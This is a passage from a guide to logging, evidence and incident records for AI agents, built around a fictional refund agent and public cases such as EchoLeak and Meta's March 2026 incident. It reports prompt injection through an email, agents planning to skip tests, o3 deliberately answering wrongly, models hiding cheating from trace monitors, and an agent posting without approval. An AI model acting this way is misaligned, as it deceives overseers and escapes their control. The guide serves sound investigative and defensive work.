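- drop the oldest messages because the conversation has grown too long
- replace several messages with a summary
- shorten a long result from a tool
- add documents, notes from the agent's memory or instructions that the customer never sees
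- alter the wording through a safety filter

Suppose a customer mentions early in a long exchange that his old card is closed. A dozen messages later, the harness replaces the first ten messages with the summary "Customer reports a cracked kettle and wants a refund". The agent then refunds the closed card instead of handing the case to staff. The summary left the closed card out of the agent's context, so the engineer should fix the summarising step, not the prompt. Anyone reading only the stored conversation would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored what the customer said.

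tianpan.co therefore recommends logging exactly what the harness sent to the model, after every change. Rerunning the case from the full conversation would give the model a sentence it never had the first time. Most teams save only what is new at each step because complete copies take up much more space. The sample entry avoids most of that cost by storing each text once and listing the texts in order, so that someone can rebuild the context later. This works only if the harness saves the summary that it sent, as well as the messages that the summary replaced.

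Even a careful deployer may lack part of the agent's context. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the test, the harness and the model provider each supply some of an agent's instructions, which makes it hard to establish exactly what the agent saw. They were writing about evaluations, but the refund shop would face the same difficulty if its provider added instructions after receiving each request.

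They also recommend logging what an agent's grader received, the rules it applied and what it decided, because the grader may be wrong. If the shop uses a second model to review refunds, it should log the same details for that model. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a bad refund marked "approved" can't tell whether the reviewing model misjudged the evidence or never received it.

### Documents and tools

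A log records events, but an investigator also needs to know how the system worked at the time. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers to retain three kinds of information, which they link to the possible causes of an incident:

- **Activity logs** contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters, together with times and identifiers.
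- **System documentation and access** covers design and training documents, versions, settings and a history of changes. In serious cases, it also includes a secure way for investigators to run the same system.
- **Tool information** covers each tool's version, instructions, access requirements and errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what the company should have ready if investigators ask. For example, a report might contain a redacted log while the company keeps the complete one.

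The refund shop can keep its own prompts, harness code and change history, but the provider has the training records and the model, and may retire the version that caused the trouble. Before signing a contract, the shop should ask how long each version will remain available and whether an investigator could use it after it is retired.

The logs must include each tool's reply, because the data behind it can change. This is easy to overlook because tools seem to give plain facts. Suppose the order database gave a delivery date of 15 October on Saturday, and on Monday a member of staff corrected it to 5 September. The agent's refund now looks like a breach of the 30-day limit, and only a saved copy of the tool's reply would show that the refund was right on the information the agent had. tianpan.co makes the same point about Air Canada's chatbot, which quoted a refund policy that other pages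 on the airline's website contradicted. Nobody can tell whether the model invented the policy or received the wrong page without a record of the document the chatbot retrieved.

Some details never reach the agent's log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser, where screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

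Outsiders can establish little without these records, as Ezell and colleagues' main case shows. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was already in ordinary use. A malicious email could lead Copilot to disclose private information, and Microsoft fixed the weakness. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public notices that Copilot's filters had not stopped the attack, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the email's instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts in between, the reasoning trace and the history of changes to the filters.

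Practice 5 of the October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA covers similar ground, mainly for laboratories. According to the National Law Review, it asks organisations to:

- preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), saved versions from training, computing environments, network logs and rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them
- keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering and are complete enough to reconstruct trajectories, tool calls and reasoning traces
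- have people verify the key facts, and have models from a different family cross-check them
- investigate similar agents for involvement or for the same failure of controls

A company that rents its model can't preserve the weights, but it can ask the provider to do so. It can follow the other points with little change. The advice to use a different model family is sensible because two versions of the same model may misread a log in the same way, in which case their agreement adds little. Rejected tool calls are worth keeping because they may show what an agent was trying to do before a request succeeded.

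### OpenTelemetry's common format

If every harness uses its own field names, an investigator has to learn each set before comparing agents across harnesses. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for the data software produces about its own operation. The names beginning with "gen_ai" in the sample entry come from its conventions for generative AI.

The basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Spans can contain other spans, so the whole refund run would be one span containing a smaller span for each model call and tool call. This structure suits agents because it preserves the order of events and links each run to its parts.

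But the conventions leave the most important evidence optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists the model's name and the amount of text it processed as "Recommended", but the messages that went into the model as "Opt-In". An operator could install software that follows the conventions, see every call listed, and discover only after an incident that nobody had turned on text recording. There is a good privacy reason for this default, but it means the operator should send a test email and check that its words reach the log.

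The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions for generative AI had "Development" status in May 2026 and describes changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.38 added details of tool calls. An investigator searching a year of logs may therefore have to look for the same field under two names. Each entry should include the version of the conventions it follows.

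Logs can also have gaps where an agent connects to outside tools. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared method of linking models to other software. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, notes that the conventions can link records on both sides of such a connection, but not every MCP implementation produces the necessary data. It lists the areas the conventions cover as model calls, agents and workflows, MCP, optional content and evaluation results. The list does not include approvals and refusals by the harness, so the shop would probably have to add its own fields for them, as the sample entry does.

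According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering updates or additions to its guidance on managing logs, including material on AI telemetry and forensic evidence, but it has set no deadline. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* says the existing guidance has not been meaningfully updated in two decades.

### Detecting changes to a log

Anyone who can edit a log can edit the evidence. An employee may want to hide a mistake, and an agent with broad access could alter the file itself. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

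h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, H is the hash function, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0. For three entries:

- h_1 = H(h_0 ‖ e_1)
- h_2 = H(h_1 ‖ e_2)
- h_3 = H(h_2 ‖ e_3)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results are far too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Starting from h_0 = 7, the first hash is 31 × 7 + 60 = 277. The table gives the remaining hashes, along with the results if someone later changes the second refund from $180 to $18.

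| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 277 | $60 | 277 |
| 2 | $180 | 791 | $18 | 629 |
| 3 | $45 | 638 | $45 | 601 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 629 instead of 791 and knows something is wrong. If the culprit also replaces 791 with 629, the third hash no longer matches. But someone with full control of the log can replace that hash too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The only remaining sign is that the chain now ends in 601 instead of 638.

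For this reason, somebody has to keep a copy of the latest hash where neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change it. According to tianpan.co, an attacker cannot insert an event without breaking the chain, but this is true only if the attacker can't recalculate the later hashes or if an outside copy exists. The outside copy also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain, but the final hash no longer matches the copy.

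The shop might send the latest hash to its accountants every hour. Someone could then rewrite at most the past hour's entries without contradicting a copy. (The toy function would be useless for this, because it has only 997 possible results and anyone could find a false entry that gives the right one. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

A sound chain protects entries from later changes, but it doesn't prove that they were true when the harness wrote them. If the harness had written "refund failed" after the lost reply on Saturday, the chain would have preserved that false statement.

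The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If another program used the agent's payment key, the harness wouldn't record the payment. A logging program might also crash for ten minutes and then continue the chain from its last hash, leaving no broken link. The operator can reveal some of these gaps by having the harness write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens. A missing entry then needs an explanation. These entries don't reveal payments that never pass through the harness.

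### Records made by other systems

The best check on the agent's log is a record that a different organisation or system made for its own purposes. The payment company recorded Ruth's two refunds because it had moved money twice. Its record didn't depend on what the harness reported, and the lost reply could not affect it.

TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and keeping the receiving system's log where the agent cannot access it. To hide a refund completely, a person or agent would then have to make matching changes in two systems with different administrators.

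Comparing the records can reveal several different problems:

- A payment without a matching tool call suggests that someone used the key outside the harness or that the log has a gap.
- A tool call without a payment may have failed, or the payment may still be in a queue.
- Two payments for one confirmation point to a lost reply and a second attempt.

The comparison is much easier if the harness includes the run and call numbers in the payment reference. Otherwise, the operator has to match payments by time, order and amount, which is unreliable when 48 customers have returned the same $60 kettle.

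Two logs are independent only if a fault in one doesn't carry over to the other. If a security platform receives a copy of the harness's log, the copy has the same errors as the original. An agent with administrator rights to the shop's cloud account might be able to alter both its own log and the database's. The payment company's record identifies the key that authorised each refund, but not why the refund was made.

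### Reasoning traces as evidence

Only the reasoning trace seems to show why an agent acted as it did. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted to collect more data at this level.

Laboratory tests support keeping the traces. Ezell and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote down a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Models in that study reasoned about this kind of cheating before doing it. Kirgis and colleagues describe another 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because performing too well would count against it. Judged by its answers alone, the model would have looked bad at physics. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it appears in any external action.

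A trace can also leave out what mattered. Ezell and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that led to its action. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers strongly penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping. A deployer usually doesn't know whether its provider trained a model this way, so a clean trace is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

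A suspicious trace also needs to be checked against what the agent did. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues list, o3 considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. An investigator who read only the trace would have wrongly accused it of underperforming on purpose.

An investigator should treat the presence of a telling remark differently from its absence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that hidden text in an email caused a bad refund. Suppose also that traces mention such text in 40% of cases where it was the cause and 1% of the others.

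- If the trace mentions the text, the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.
- If it doesn't, the odds fall only to about 0.15:1, a probability of about 13%.

A mention would make her nearly certain, but the lack of one would barely change her view. The true percentages for the refund agent are unknown because these studies tested models in laboratories, not products in service.

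The log should record whether the provider supplied the full trace or a summary, since summarising is another step at which information can be lost. It should also keep the original trace separate from any later explanation by the agent. Investigators can check individual claims in the trace against other records. For example, if the trace refers to a nine-day-old order but the database returned a date five months earlier, they have found a misreading that the refund request alone would not reveal. CISA's guide is similarly cautious about AI tools that help analyse logs, classing their output as derived data rather than an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security.

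### Private information and passwords

The details that make a log useful to an investigator can also make it dangerous to keep. The refund agent's context contains names, addresses and photographs of people's kitchens. A customer may mention that boiling water from the broken kettle put her in hospital. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop thought preserving prompts, outputs and tool records conflicted with protecting the sensitive information in them.

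Logs can also collect passwords and access keys. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a payment key, the harness may copy the key into the log as part of the tool's result. Everyone who can read the log can then use the key. The harness should swap each key for a label such as "payment key 04" before it writes the entry, so that investigators know which key the agent saw and the operator knows which one to replace.

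The shop shouldn't remove all personal text from its logs, because that text may be the cause of an incident. An investigator can't look for hidden instructions in an email that the shop has deleted. It is better to keep the long texts in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, as the sample entry does. Ruth can then look through run numbers, amounts and refusals every day without reading private details such as someone's hospital visit.

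If a chained log entry contains only the hash of a customer's email, the shop can also delete the email without altering the entry and breaking the chain. The shop should calculate that hash with a secret key. Otherwise, someone could recover short items such as phone numbers by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases. They report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years after a detected breach of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. A deployer with such an agreement has to keep its own copy.

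Keeping logs for thirty days may be too short. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May 2026. These incidents happened during the laboratories' training or evaluation, but the affected organisations needed their own logs to investigate. With the 90-day retention that TechRadar calls typical, Australia would have had six days left to save the evidence, and the three companies would have lost their logs from the day of the breach about a month before Google's confirmation.

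US federal rules offer one comparison, though they cover cybersecurity logs in general. According to Mondaq, a 2021 memorandum set baselines of 12 months of active storage and 18 months of archive storage for priority logs. Its replacement in May 2026 reduced these to six months in searchable form and 12 months in retrievable form. According to the new memorandum, quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026), keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had proved unworkable and too expensive for most agencies.

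The cost for an agent depends heavily on how the harness stores the context. Suppose each step adds 8 kilobytes of new text, and a run has 50 steps. If the harness saves the whole context every time, it stores 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 10,200 kilobytes per run. If it saves each new text once, it stores 8 × 50 = 400 kilobytes. For a company with 200,000 runs a day:

- Complete copies take up about 2 terabytes a day, or 745 terabytes a year.
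- Texts stored once take up 80 gigabytes a day, or 29 terabytes a year.

tianpan.co estimates that archive storage costs roughly a hundredth as much as fast storage. If fast, searchable storage costs $1 per gigabyte a month (an assumed price), keeping 29 terabytes according to the federal periods would cost about $14,750 a month, nearly all of it for the six searchable months. Keeping only the last three days searchable and archiving the rest of the year would cost about $530.

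Under the cheaper plan, finding every run with the same fault is slow. The company could therefore keep a small index of run numbers, customers, tools, amounts and refusals searchable for the whole year. At 1 kilobyte per step, this adds about $3,650 a month. That seems a good compromise, because investigators usually search by these details and need the full text of only a few runs.

Storage cost hardly matters for the refund shop, because its 120 emails a day, with four model calls each, would produce only about 1.4 gigabytes of text a year. Privacy is a better reason to delete logs. The shop might keep the full text for six months and the record of refunds and decisions for longer, with a way to suspend deletion for any run under investigation. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the evidence in practice 5 with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident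 happens.

Operators need to store records of every run. A random sample can show them common faults, but it may leave out the particular refund that a customer complains about next month. CISA's guide warns against keeping the only lasting copy of the logs in a central analysis platform, since the platform may discard details as it processes the data.

Log deletion has to stop quickly once something goes wrong. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations into employees' unapproved use of AI tools. She says firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first, often before her team arrives. On many occasions, organisations have taken three days to report that they couldn't find the logs she asked for or had never stored them. The refund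 shop can test in advance whether it can find its own logs by including a search in its quarterly drill. Ruth picks a refund from three months ago, tries to retrieve the complete context, the harness's decision and the payment company's record, and notes how long it takes.

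## What goes into an incident record

An incident record is a file that people open for one event and add to until they close it. In the record for the double refund, Ruth writes why she let the agent keep running that afternoon and who repaid the seller. Neither fact is in the log entry, which ends with "no reply after 10 seconds, outcome unknown", or in the payment company's records, which show that the money left twice.

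### Four documents about one event

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The harness and other software, automatically | Operators and investigators | To preserve events as they occur |
| Incident record | The operators handling the event | The next shift, the agent's owner and later investigators | To coordinate the response and keep track of decisions |
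| After-action review | The people involved, preferably led by someone from another team | Anyone who runs similar agents | To work out what to change |
| Public report | The company, often with lawyers and press staff | Customers, affected third parties and other operators | To explain the event to people who can't see the company's systems |

Operators who expect the public to read their incident record may leave out things that colleagues need. Ruth's note that the payment company might be losing replies would help the engineer at one o'clock, but it would be an unfair accusation in a public report. Operators can also err by publishing the first hour's notes as findings. In the Replit case, they would have wrongly reported that the database was gone for good.

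The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests using AI to help draft incident reports. Someone then has to check every sentence against the evidence, because a model can produce a confident account of something that never happened, as Wu's assistant did with its "platform crisis".

### Opening a record and setting its severity

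Operators need a written threshold for opening a record. Without one, a busy person will usually decide that the event is too small. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which explains how the company runs large online services, gives similar advice about after-action reviews, which it calls postmortems. It recommends deciding beforehand which events require one, and its examples include any loss of data, an outage that users notice, and a failure of monitoring. The refund shop might open a record whenever:

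- the agent breaches its scope and the harness lets the action through
- someone outside the shop loses money or privacy
- an operator pauses the agent or revokes a key because of a suspected fault
- a log or monitor stops working for more than an hour
- a complaint reveals a fault that the monitors missed

The double refund meets the second and last conditions. In CoSAI's example division of work, an engineer declares the incident, and an incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for that decision. Ruth does both jobs in the shop. Anyone on duty should be able to open a record, because closing a false alarm takes only a few minutes.

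The person who opens the record also sets its severity, which determines how quickly people have to respond. The shop could use these levels:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends private addresses to strangers, or loses more than $5,000 | Pause the agent and call its owner at any hour |
| 2 | The agent loses $500 to $5,000 | Tell the owner within an hour |
| 3 | The agent causes a smaller loss that the shop can repay | Repay it and start the repair the same day |
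| Near miss | A control fails but nobody suffers a loss | Review within a week |

The double refund is level 3. If Ruth had found 20 more like it, the loss would have reached $1,260 and she would have raised the incident to level 2. The record would still show the original level, along with the time of the change. Early estimates are often wrong, so it is safer to choose the more severe level when in doubt and lower it later.

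Severity levels from different organisations are hard to compare because they measure different things. The shop's levels set how urgently to respond. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's scale, which classifies harm or potential harm and runs from hazard and serious hazard through incident and serious incident to disaster. Ruth could not use that scale to decide whether to wake anyone up.

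### From first facts to proof of repair

Ruth first writes down what she knows, which is that a seller has complained and the payment company shows two refunds for one order. She then lists the evidence she has saved, noting when she saved each item, where she put the copy and who has handled it since. CoSAI calls this last part the chain of custody. It lets a later reader check that the trajectory in the file is the one Ruth copied.

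The timeline is the core of the record. Each line needs a source:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 14:03:07 | The agent requests a $60 refund | Harness log |
| 14:03:17 | The harness stops waiting for a reply | Harness log |
| 14:03:18 | The agent tries again and receives a confirmation | Harness log |
| Monday, 10:20 | Ruth reads the trajectory and marks the error as resolved | Her note in the queue |
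| 12:10 | The seller complains | Email |
| 12:25 | Ruth finds both payments and opens the record | Payment company's records |
| 12:40 | Ruth credits the seller with $60 | Shop's accounts |
| 12:50 | Ruth decides to leave the agent running | Decision entry |
| 14:45 | The engineer releases a block on second attempts | Change history |

CoSAI recommends documenting the timeline from detection to resolution. For this incident, a timeline starting at detection would show only the repair, which took two hours and twenty minutes, and omit the 46 hours when nobody knew about the fault. The timeline should therefore start with the agent's first relevant action.

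Each decision gets its own entry, with the name of the person who took it, the reason and the alternatives:

> **12:50, Ruth.** I'm leaving the agent running. The fault occurs only when a lost reply is followed by a second attempt, and the engineer can block second attempts today. I considered pausing all refunds. I don't know how often replies get lost.

Ruth should write this at the time. If a second seller lost $60 at two o'clock, everyone would think afterwards that she obviously should have paused the agent. The entry records what she knew at 12:50, including what information she knew she was missing.

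The effects section covers each party separately. The seller was $60 short until Ruth repaid her, the customer received $60 too much, and the shop has to decide whether to ask for it back. In the causes section, Ruth can enter only a provisional explanation on Monday, because finding out why an agent acted usually requires reconstructing the run.

Every corrective action then needs an owner, a deadline and proof that it worked. The engineer tested his block on 80 saved emails, but those tests prove little about this fault unless at least one involved a lost reply. He should connect the harness to a dummy payment service, withhold its reply and check that only one payment goes through. The agent's owner closes the record after seeing that result. If an action turns out to be impractical, the owner can close it unfinished, but must record why the shop accepts the remaining risk.

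### Facts, inferences and corrections

Ruth divides what she writes about the event into three kinds of statement:

- **Fact:** the payment company paid $60 twice, eleven seconds apart.
- **Inference:** the reply to the first request got lost. The company recorded a success and the harness received nothing.
- **Unknown:** whether the fault was in the shop's connection or the payment company's system.

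If she wrote only that "the payment company lost a reply", the next operator might treat that as established and never check the shop's own connection. Eurasia Review likewise recommends separating an agent's observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about its intentions. For example, a record should note that the Replit agent wrote that it "panicked", but still list the cause of the deletion as unknown.

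Suppose the payment company tells Ruth on Thursday that its reply did arrive, but after 12 seconds, when the harness had already stopped waiting. She adds a dated correction with her name and the source, and leaves Monday's inference in place. If she replaced it, a reader couldn't tell why the engineer had blocked second attempts instead of making the harness wait longer. People could also suspect her of rewriting the file to make Monday's decisions look better. The exception is passwords and private details, which Ruth should remove, noting what she removed and why.

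### Why near misses deserve a record

A near miss can reveal the same fault as an incident without harming a customer, though operators have little immediate reason to write one up. If one in 20 breaches of a limit causes harm, the first breach has a 95% chance of being harmless. An operator who records it can repair the fault before a later breach does damage.

Eurasia Review proposes that a near-miss record should contain the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond that assignment, the evidence for classifying it, how people detected and contained it, any effects on third parties, and the conditions for resuming. For the refund on the five-month-old order, the most useful line would record that the refund failed by luck, because the customer's card had expired. The shop should therefore give the event two ratings, "no loss" for what happened and level 3 for what could easily have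 happened.

Operators will stop reporting near misses if they have to fill in two pages for each one. A five-line form is enough for most, and one record can cover 40 events with the same cause. Managers shouldn't set a target for reducing the number of near-miss records, because the easiest way to meet it is to report less.

People also have to feel safe reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists reporter anonymity among seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. Anonymity would be hard to provide in a team of three operators, but it is more practical in an industry-wide scheme, such as the voluntary one NASA runs for aviation.

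### Meta, March 2026

In March 2026, an in-house agent that Meta's employees used for their work contributed to a serious security incident. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information, which had seen an internal incident report, first reported the case.

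An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. The Decoder reports that unauthorised employees could access systems containing sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. The record below is based on public accounts, and cells are empty where those accounts do not include the information.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opened by, and when | |
| Severity | Sev 1, Meta's second-highest level |
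| Date of the event | Mid-March 2026, exact day unknown |
| Provider of the agent tool, and deployer | Meta |
| Agent | In-house tool similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent |
| Model and version | |
| Assignment | Analyse a colleague's technical question |
| Written scope and permissions | |
| Unapproved action | Posted an answer on the internal forum |
| What happened next | An employee followed the advice, and unauthorised employees gained access to data |
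| How Meta detected it | |
| Containment, and who ordered it | |
| Evidence preserved | |
| Duration of the exposure | Nearly two hours |
| Effects | Access to sensitive company and user data; Meta says nobody mishandled user data |
| Number of people affected | |
| Causes | Wrong advice, and an employee who acted on it; the underlying causes are unknown |
| Corrective actions | |
| Proof that they worked | |

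According to The Decoder, Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. That is reassuring only if Meta's logs recorded who opened the data during those two hours, and no public account describes a check of such logs. The record should therefore attribute the statement to Meta and list whether anyone opened the data as unknown.

It is also unclear whether the agent broke a rule. It posted without the engineer's approval, but the harness may never have required approval for forum posts. If so, the fault was a missing limit, and the post might count as a control incident only under the "implicit" part of the October definition.

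### Reviews without blame

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, put much of the responsibility on the engineer who followed the agent's advice. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes her as saying that the agent only answered a question, under a notice identifying it as automated, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. That may all be true, but telling engineers to be careful is a weak remedy, because some of them will still be tired or in a hurry.

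In a blameless review, reviewers assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, then look for what made the mistake easy to make and its effects large. At Meta, they would ask why the agent could post without approval, why one employee's change could expose so much data, and why the exposure lasted nearly two hours. The answers could lead to changes that an engineer can test.

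*Site Reliability Engineering* makes the best-known case for this approach in software, and credits aviation and health care with developing it. It mainly argues that people who expect punishment will hide problems. A company also can't repair its employees the way it can repair a system, so it learns more by studying the conditions they worked in. In the refund shop, Ruth marked the faulty run as resolved on Monday morning. If she expected a reprimand, she might leave that out of the timeline, and nobody would learn that a trajectory can show only one confirmation when two payments were made.

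CoSAI likewise tells organisations to focus on improving the system and to hold the review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. By then people have had some rest but can still remember why they did things.

Critics object that blameless reviews can protect the people with the most power. A finding that "the agent had excessive permissions" leaves out the manager who approved them, perhaps after an engineer had warned against it. A junior employee who made a slip needs protection from unfair punishment, but a manager who saved money by ignoring a warning gets the same protection with a weaker claim to it. In the public accounts of the Meta case, for example, the spokesperson discussed what the engineer should have done, but nobody has said who let the agent post.

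Defenders of the practice reply that reviewers can avoid blame and still identify who decided what. They could write that the head of engineering gave the agent permission to post on 2 March because the pilot team found approvals slow, and then ask what she knew about the risks. The incident record already contains the names and reasons. If someone concealed evidence or repeatedly refused to pay to fix a known fault, the company can deal with that separately, with different people in charge.

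This reply is convincing only for companies that have a separate process and use it on managers. At other companies the critics are right, and the blameless review is the only examination of the event, so no one is held accountable for it.

### Three ways to catalogue incidents

Public databases collect events from many organisations, so that operators can learn from failures elsewhere. They differ in what they ask for:

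| | OECD reporting framework | AI Incident Database | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry covers | An incident or hazard | An incident, linked to published reports | An event, campaign or weakness involving an agent |
| Where entries come from | Anyone with knowledge of the event | Submitted reports that people review | Researchers' searches of public sources |
| Main fields | Title, description, the AI system's role, submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm | Title, description, date, alleged developer and deployer, and parties harmed | Source and quotation, who acted, what set off the event, how it became public and whether harm occurred |
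| Agent's autonomy | Optional | Optional | Required, or marked unknown |

The seven main fields in the OECD column are the mandatory ones. Perset and colleagues chose 29 criteria from the 88 they found in four existing systems, and made 22 of them optional so that more people could complete a report. A valid report can therefore omit much of what an operator would want to know, including the date, the system's version and the actions taken afterwards. The AI Incident Database offers more detail through two optional classification schemes, with 70 and 18 criteria.

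The Meta case shows how much the entries can differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) gives a short summary that uses "alleged" and "reportedly" throughout. It dates the incident 18 March, although the press report it links to places the event in the previous week.

The OECD also runs a monitor that automatically builds entries from news stories, and it states that these entries don't represent its official views. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) classifies the harm as one to human or fundamental rights, and the agent's task as organising or recommending. Its machine-written explanation refers to "Meta's OpenClaw" and mentions agents attacking company systems and stealing data, which happened in other events. Anyone who used such entries to count data thefts could wrongly include the Meta incident.

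### What the Agent Incident Registry can measure

*The Agent Incident Registry* has the fields best suited to agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including vendors' security notices, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source they could retrieve and a supporting word-for-word quotation. If the source doesn't mention a detail, the field is marked unknown.

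One person assigned or settled the original labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. People tend to agree with an answer they can already see, so this check could catch obvious errors but couldn't show whether two people working independently would classify the records alike. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and give no figure for agreement. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

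Who acted is one of the harder labels to assign. The registry separates events in which the agent acted from those in which a person acted on its output. The Meta case has elements of both, because the agent posted without approval and an employee then made the damaging change. The registry marks such borderline cases as debatable, and 113 records have that mark.

In 336 records, a generative AI system was involved and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 led to realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. That is 24%, but it doesn't mean that agents cause harm 24% of the time. The share depends mostly on how the events became public:

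| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share of harmful events would fall to 19% (81 ÷ 436) without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%. Calculating the risk per run would require the total number of runs, which nobody has. Eighty-one harmful events would be about one in 123,000 if there were ten million runs, or one in 123 million if there were ten billion. The count is also incomplete because many companies never publish their incidents.

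The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. Harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents and 8% of those on assistants, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosed weaknesses or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. These figures therefore can't establish that greater autonomy increases risk, though it may well do so.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that all use prompt injection. The full registry contains 92 failures that had no attacker, and 87 of them caused harm. An operator whose agent passed every InjecAgent test would have learned nothing about that kind of failure. The shop could take a few of those 92 records and check whether its own agent would make the same mistakes.

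### What companies leave out

Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, keeps a ledger of public reports about agents that took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the ledger contained 59 incidents as of 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action in the incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

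The true delay may be longer, because a ledger of public reports can't include incidents that companies haven't yet revealed or never will. But companies may have spent some of the 70 days fixing a weakness before attackers could learn of it. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but accepted that the right delay depends on the incident and the time needed to fix it.

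Manifold found that companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents, or about 14 of the 59. They gave the exact model and version in 12%, or about seven, and commonly withheld all or part of the system prompt and the reasoning settings. Manifold benefits from drawing attention to such gaps, and it decided which details count as essential, but other operators do need several of them. If the refund shop reads that another retailer's agent paid customers twice, it can't tell whether its own agent uses the same model version unless the retailer names the version.

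## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

When Ruth opens an incident record, the causes section contains little more than a guess. Reconstruction means working out what the agent did and why, using logs and other evidence. Operators can often establish what it did within hours, but finding out why takes longer, and sometimes they never do.

Suppose that in November a customer asks the refund shop for a replacement lid for his $90 kettle. The agent refunds the $90 instead, and three days later he writes to ask where his lid is. The amount, the card and the age of the order were all within the harness's limits. But the scope covers only refund requests, so the agent should have passed the email to staff. To find out why it didn't, Ruth takes eight steps:

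1. She fixes the time window. It starts at the agent's last release, when its tests passed, and ends with the customer's second email.
2. She collects records from systems that don't depend on each other, including the harness log, the payment company's records, the mailbox and the prompt's change history.
3. She converts their clocks to one time and matches their identifiers.
4. She builds a timeline with a source for every line.
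5. She searches for related runs.
6. She writes down rival explanations and what each one predicts.
7. She and the engineer test the explanations, by replaying the run where they can.
8. She states what remains unknown.

### Clocks, deleted evidence and related runs

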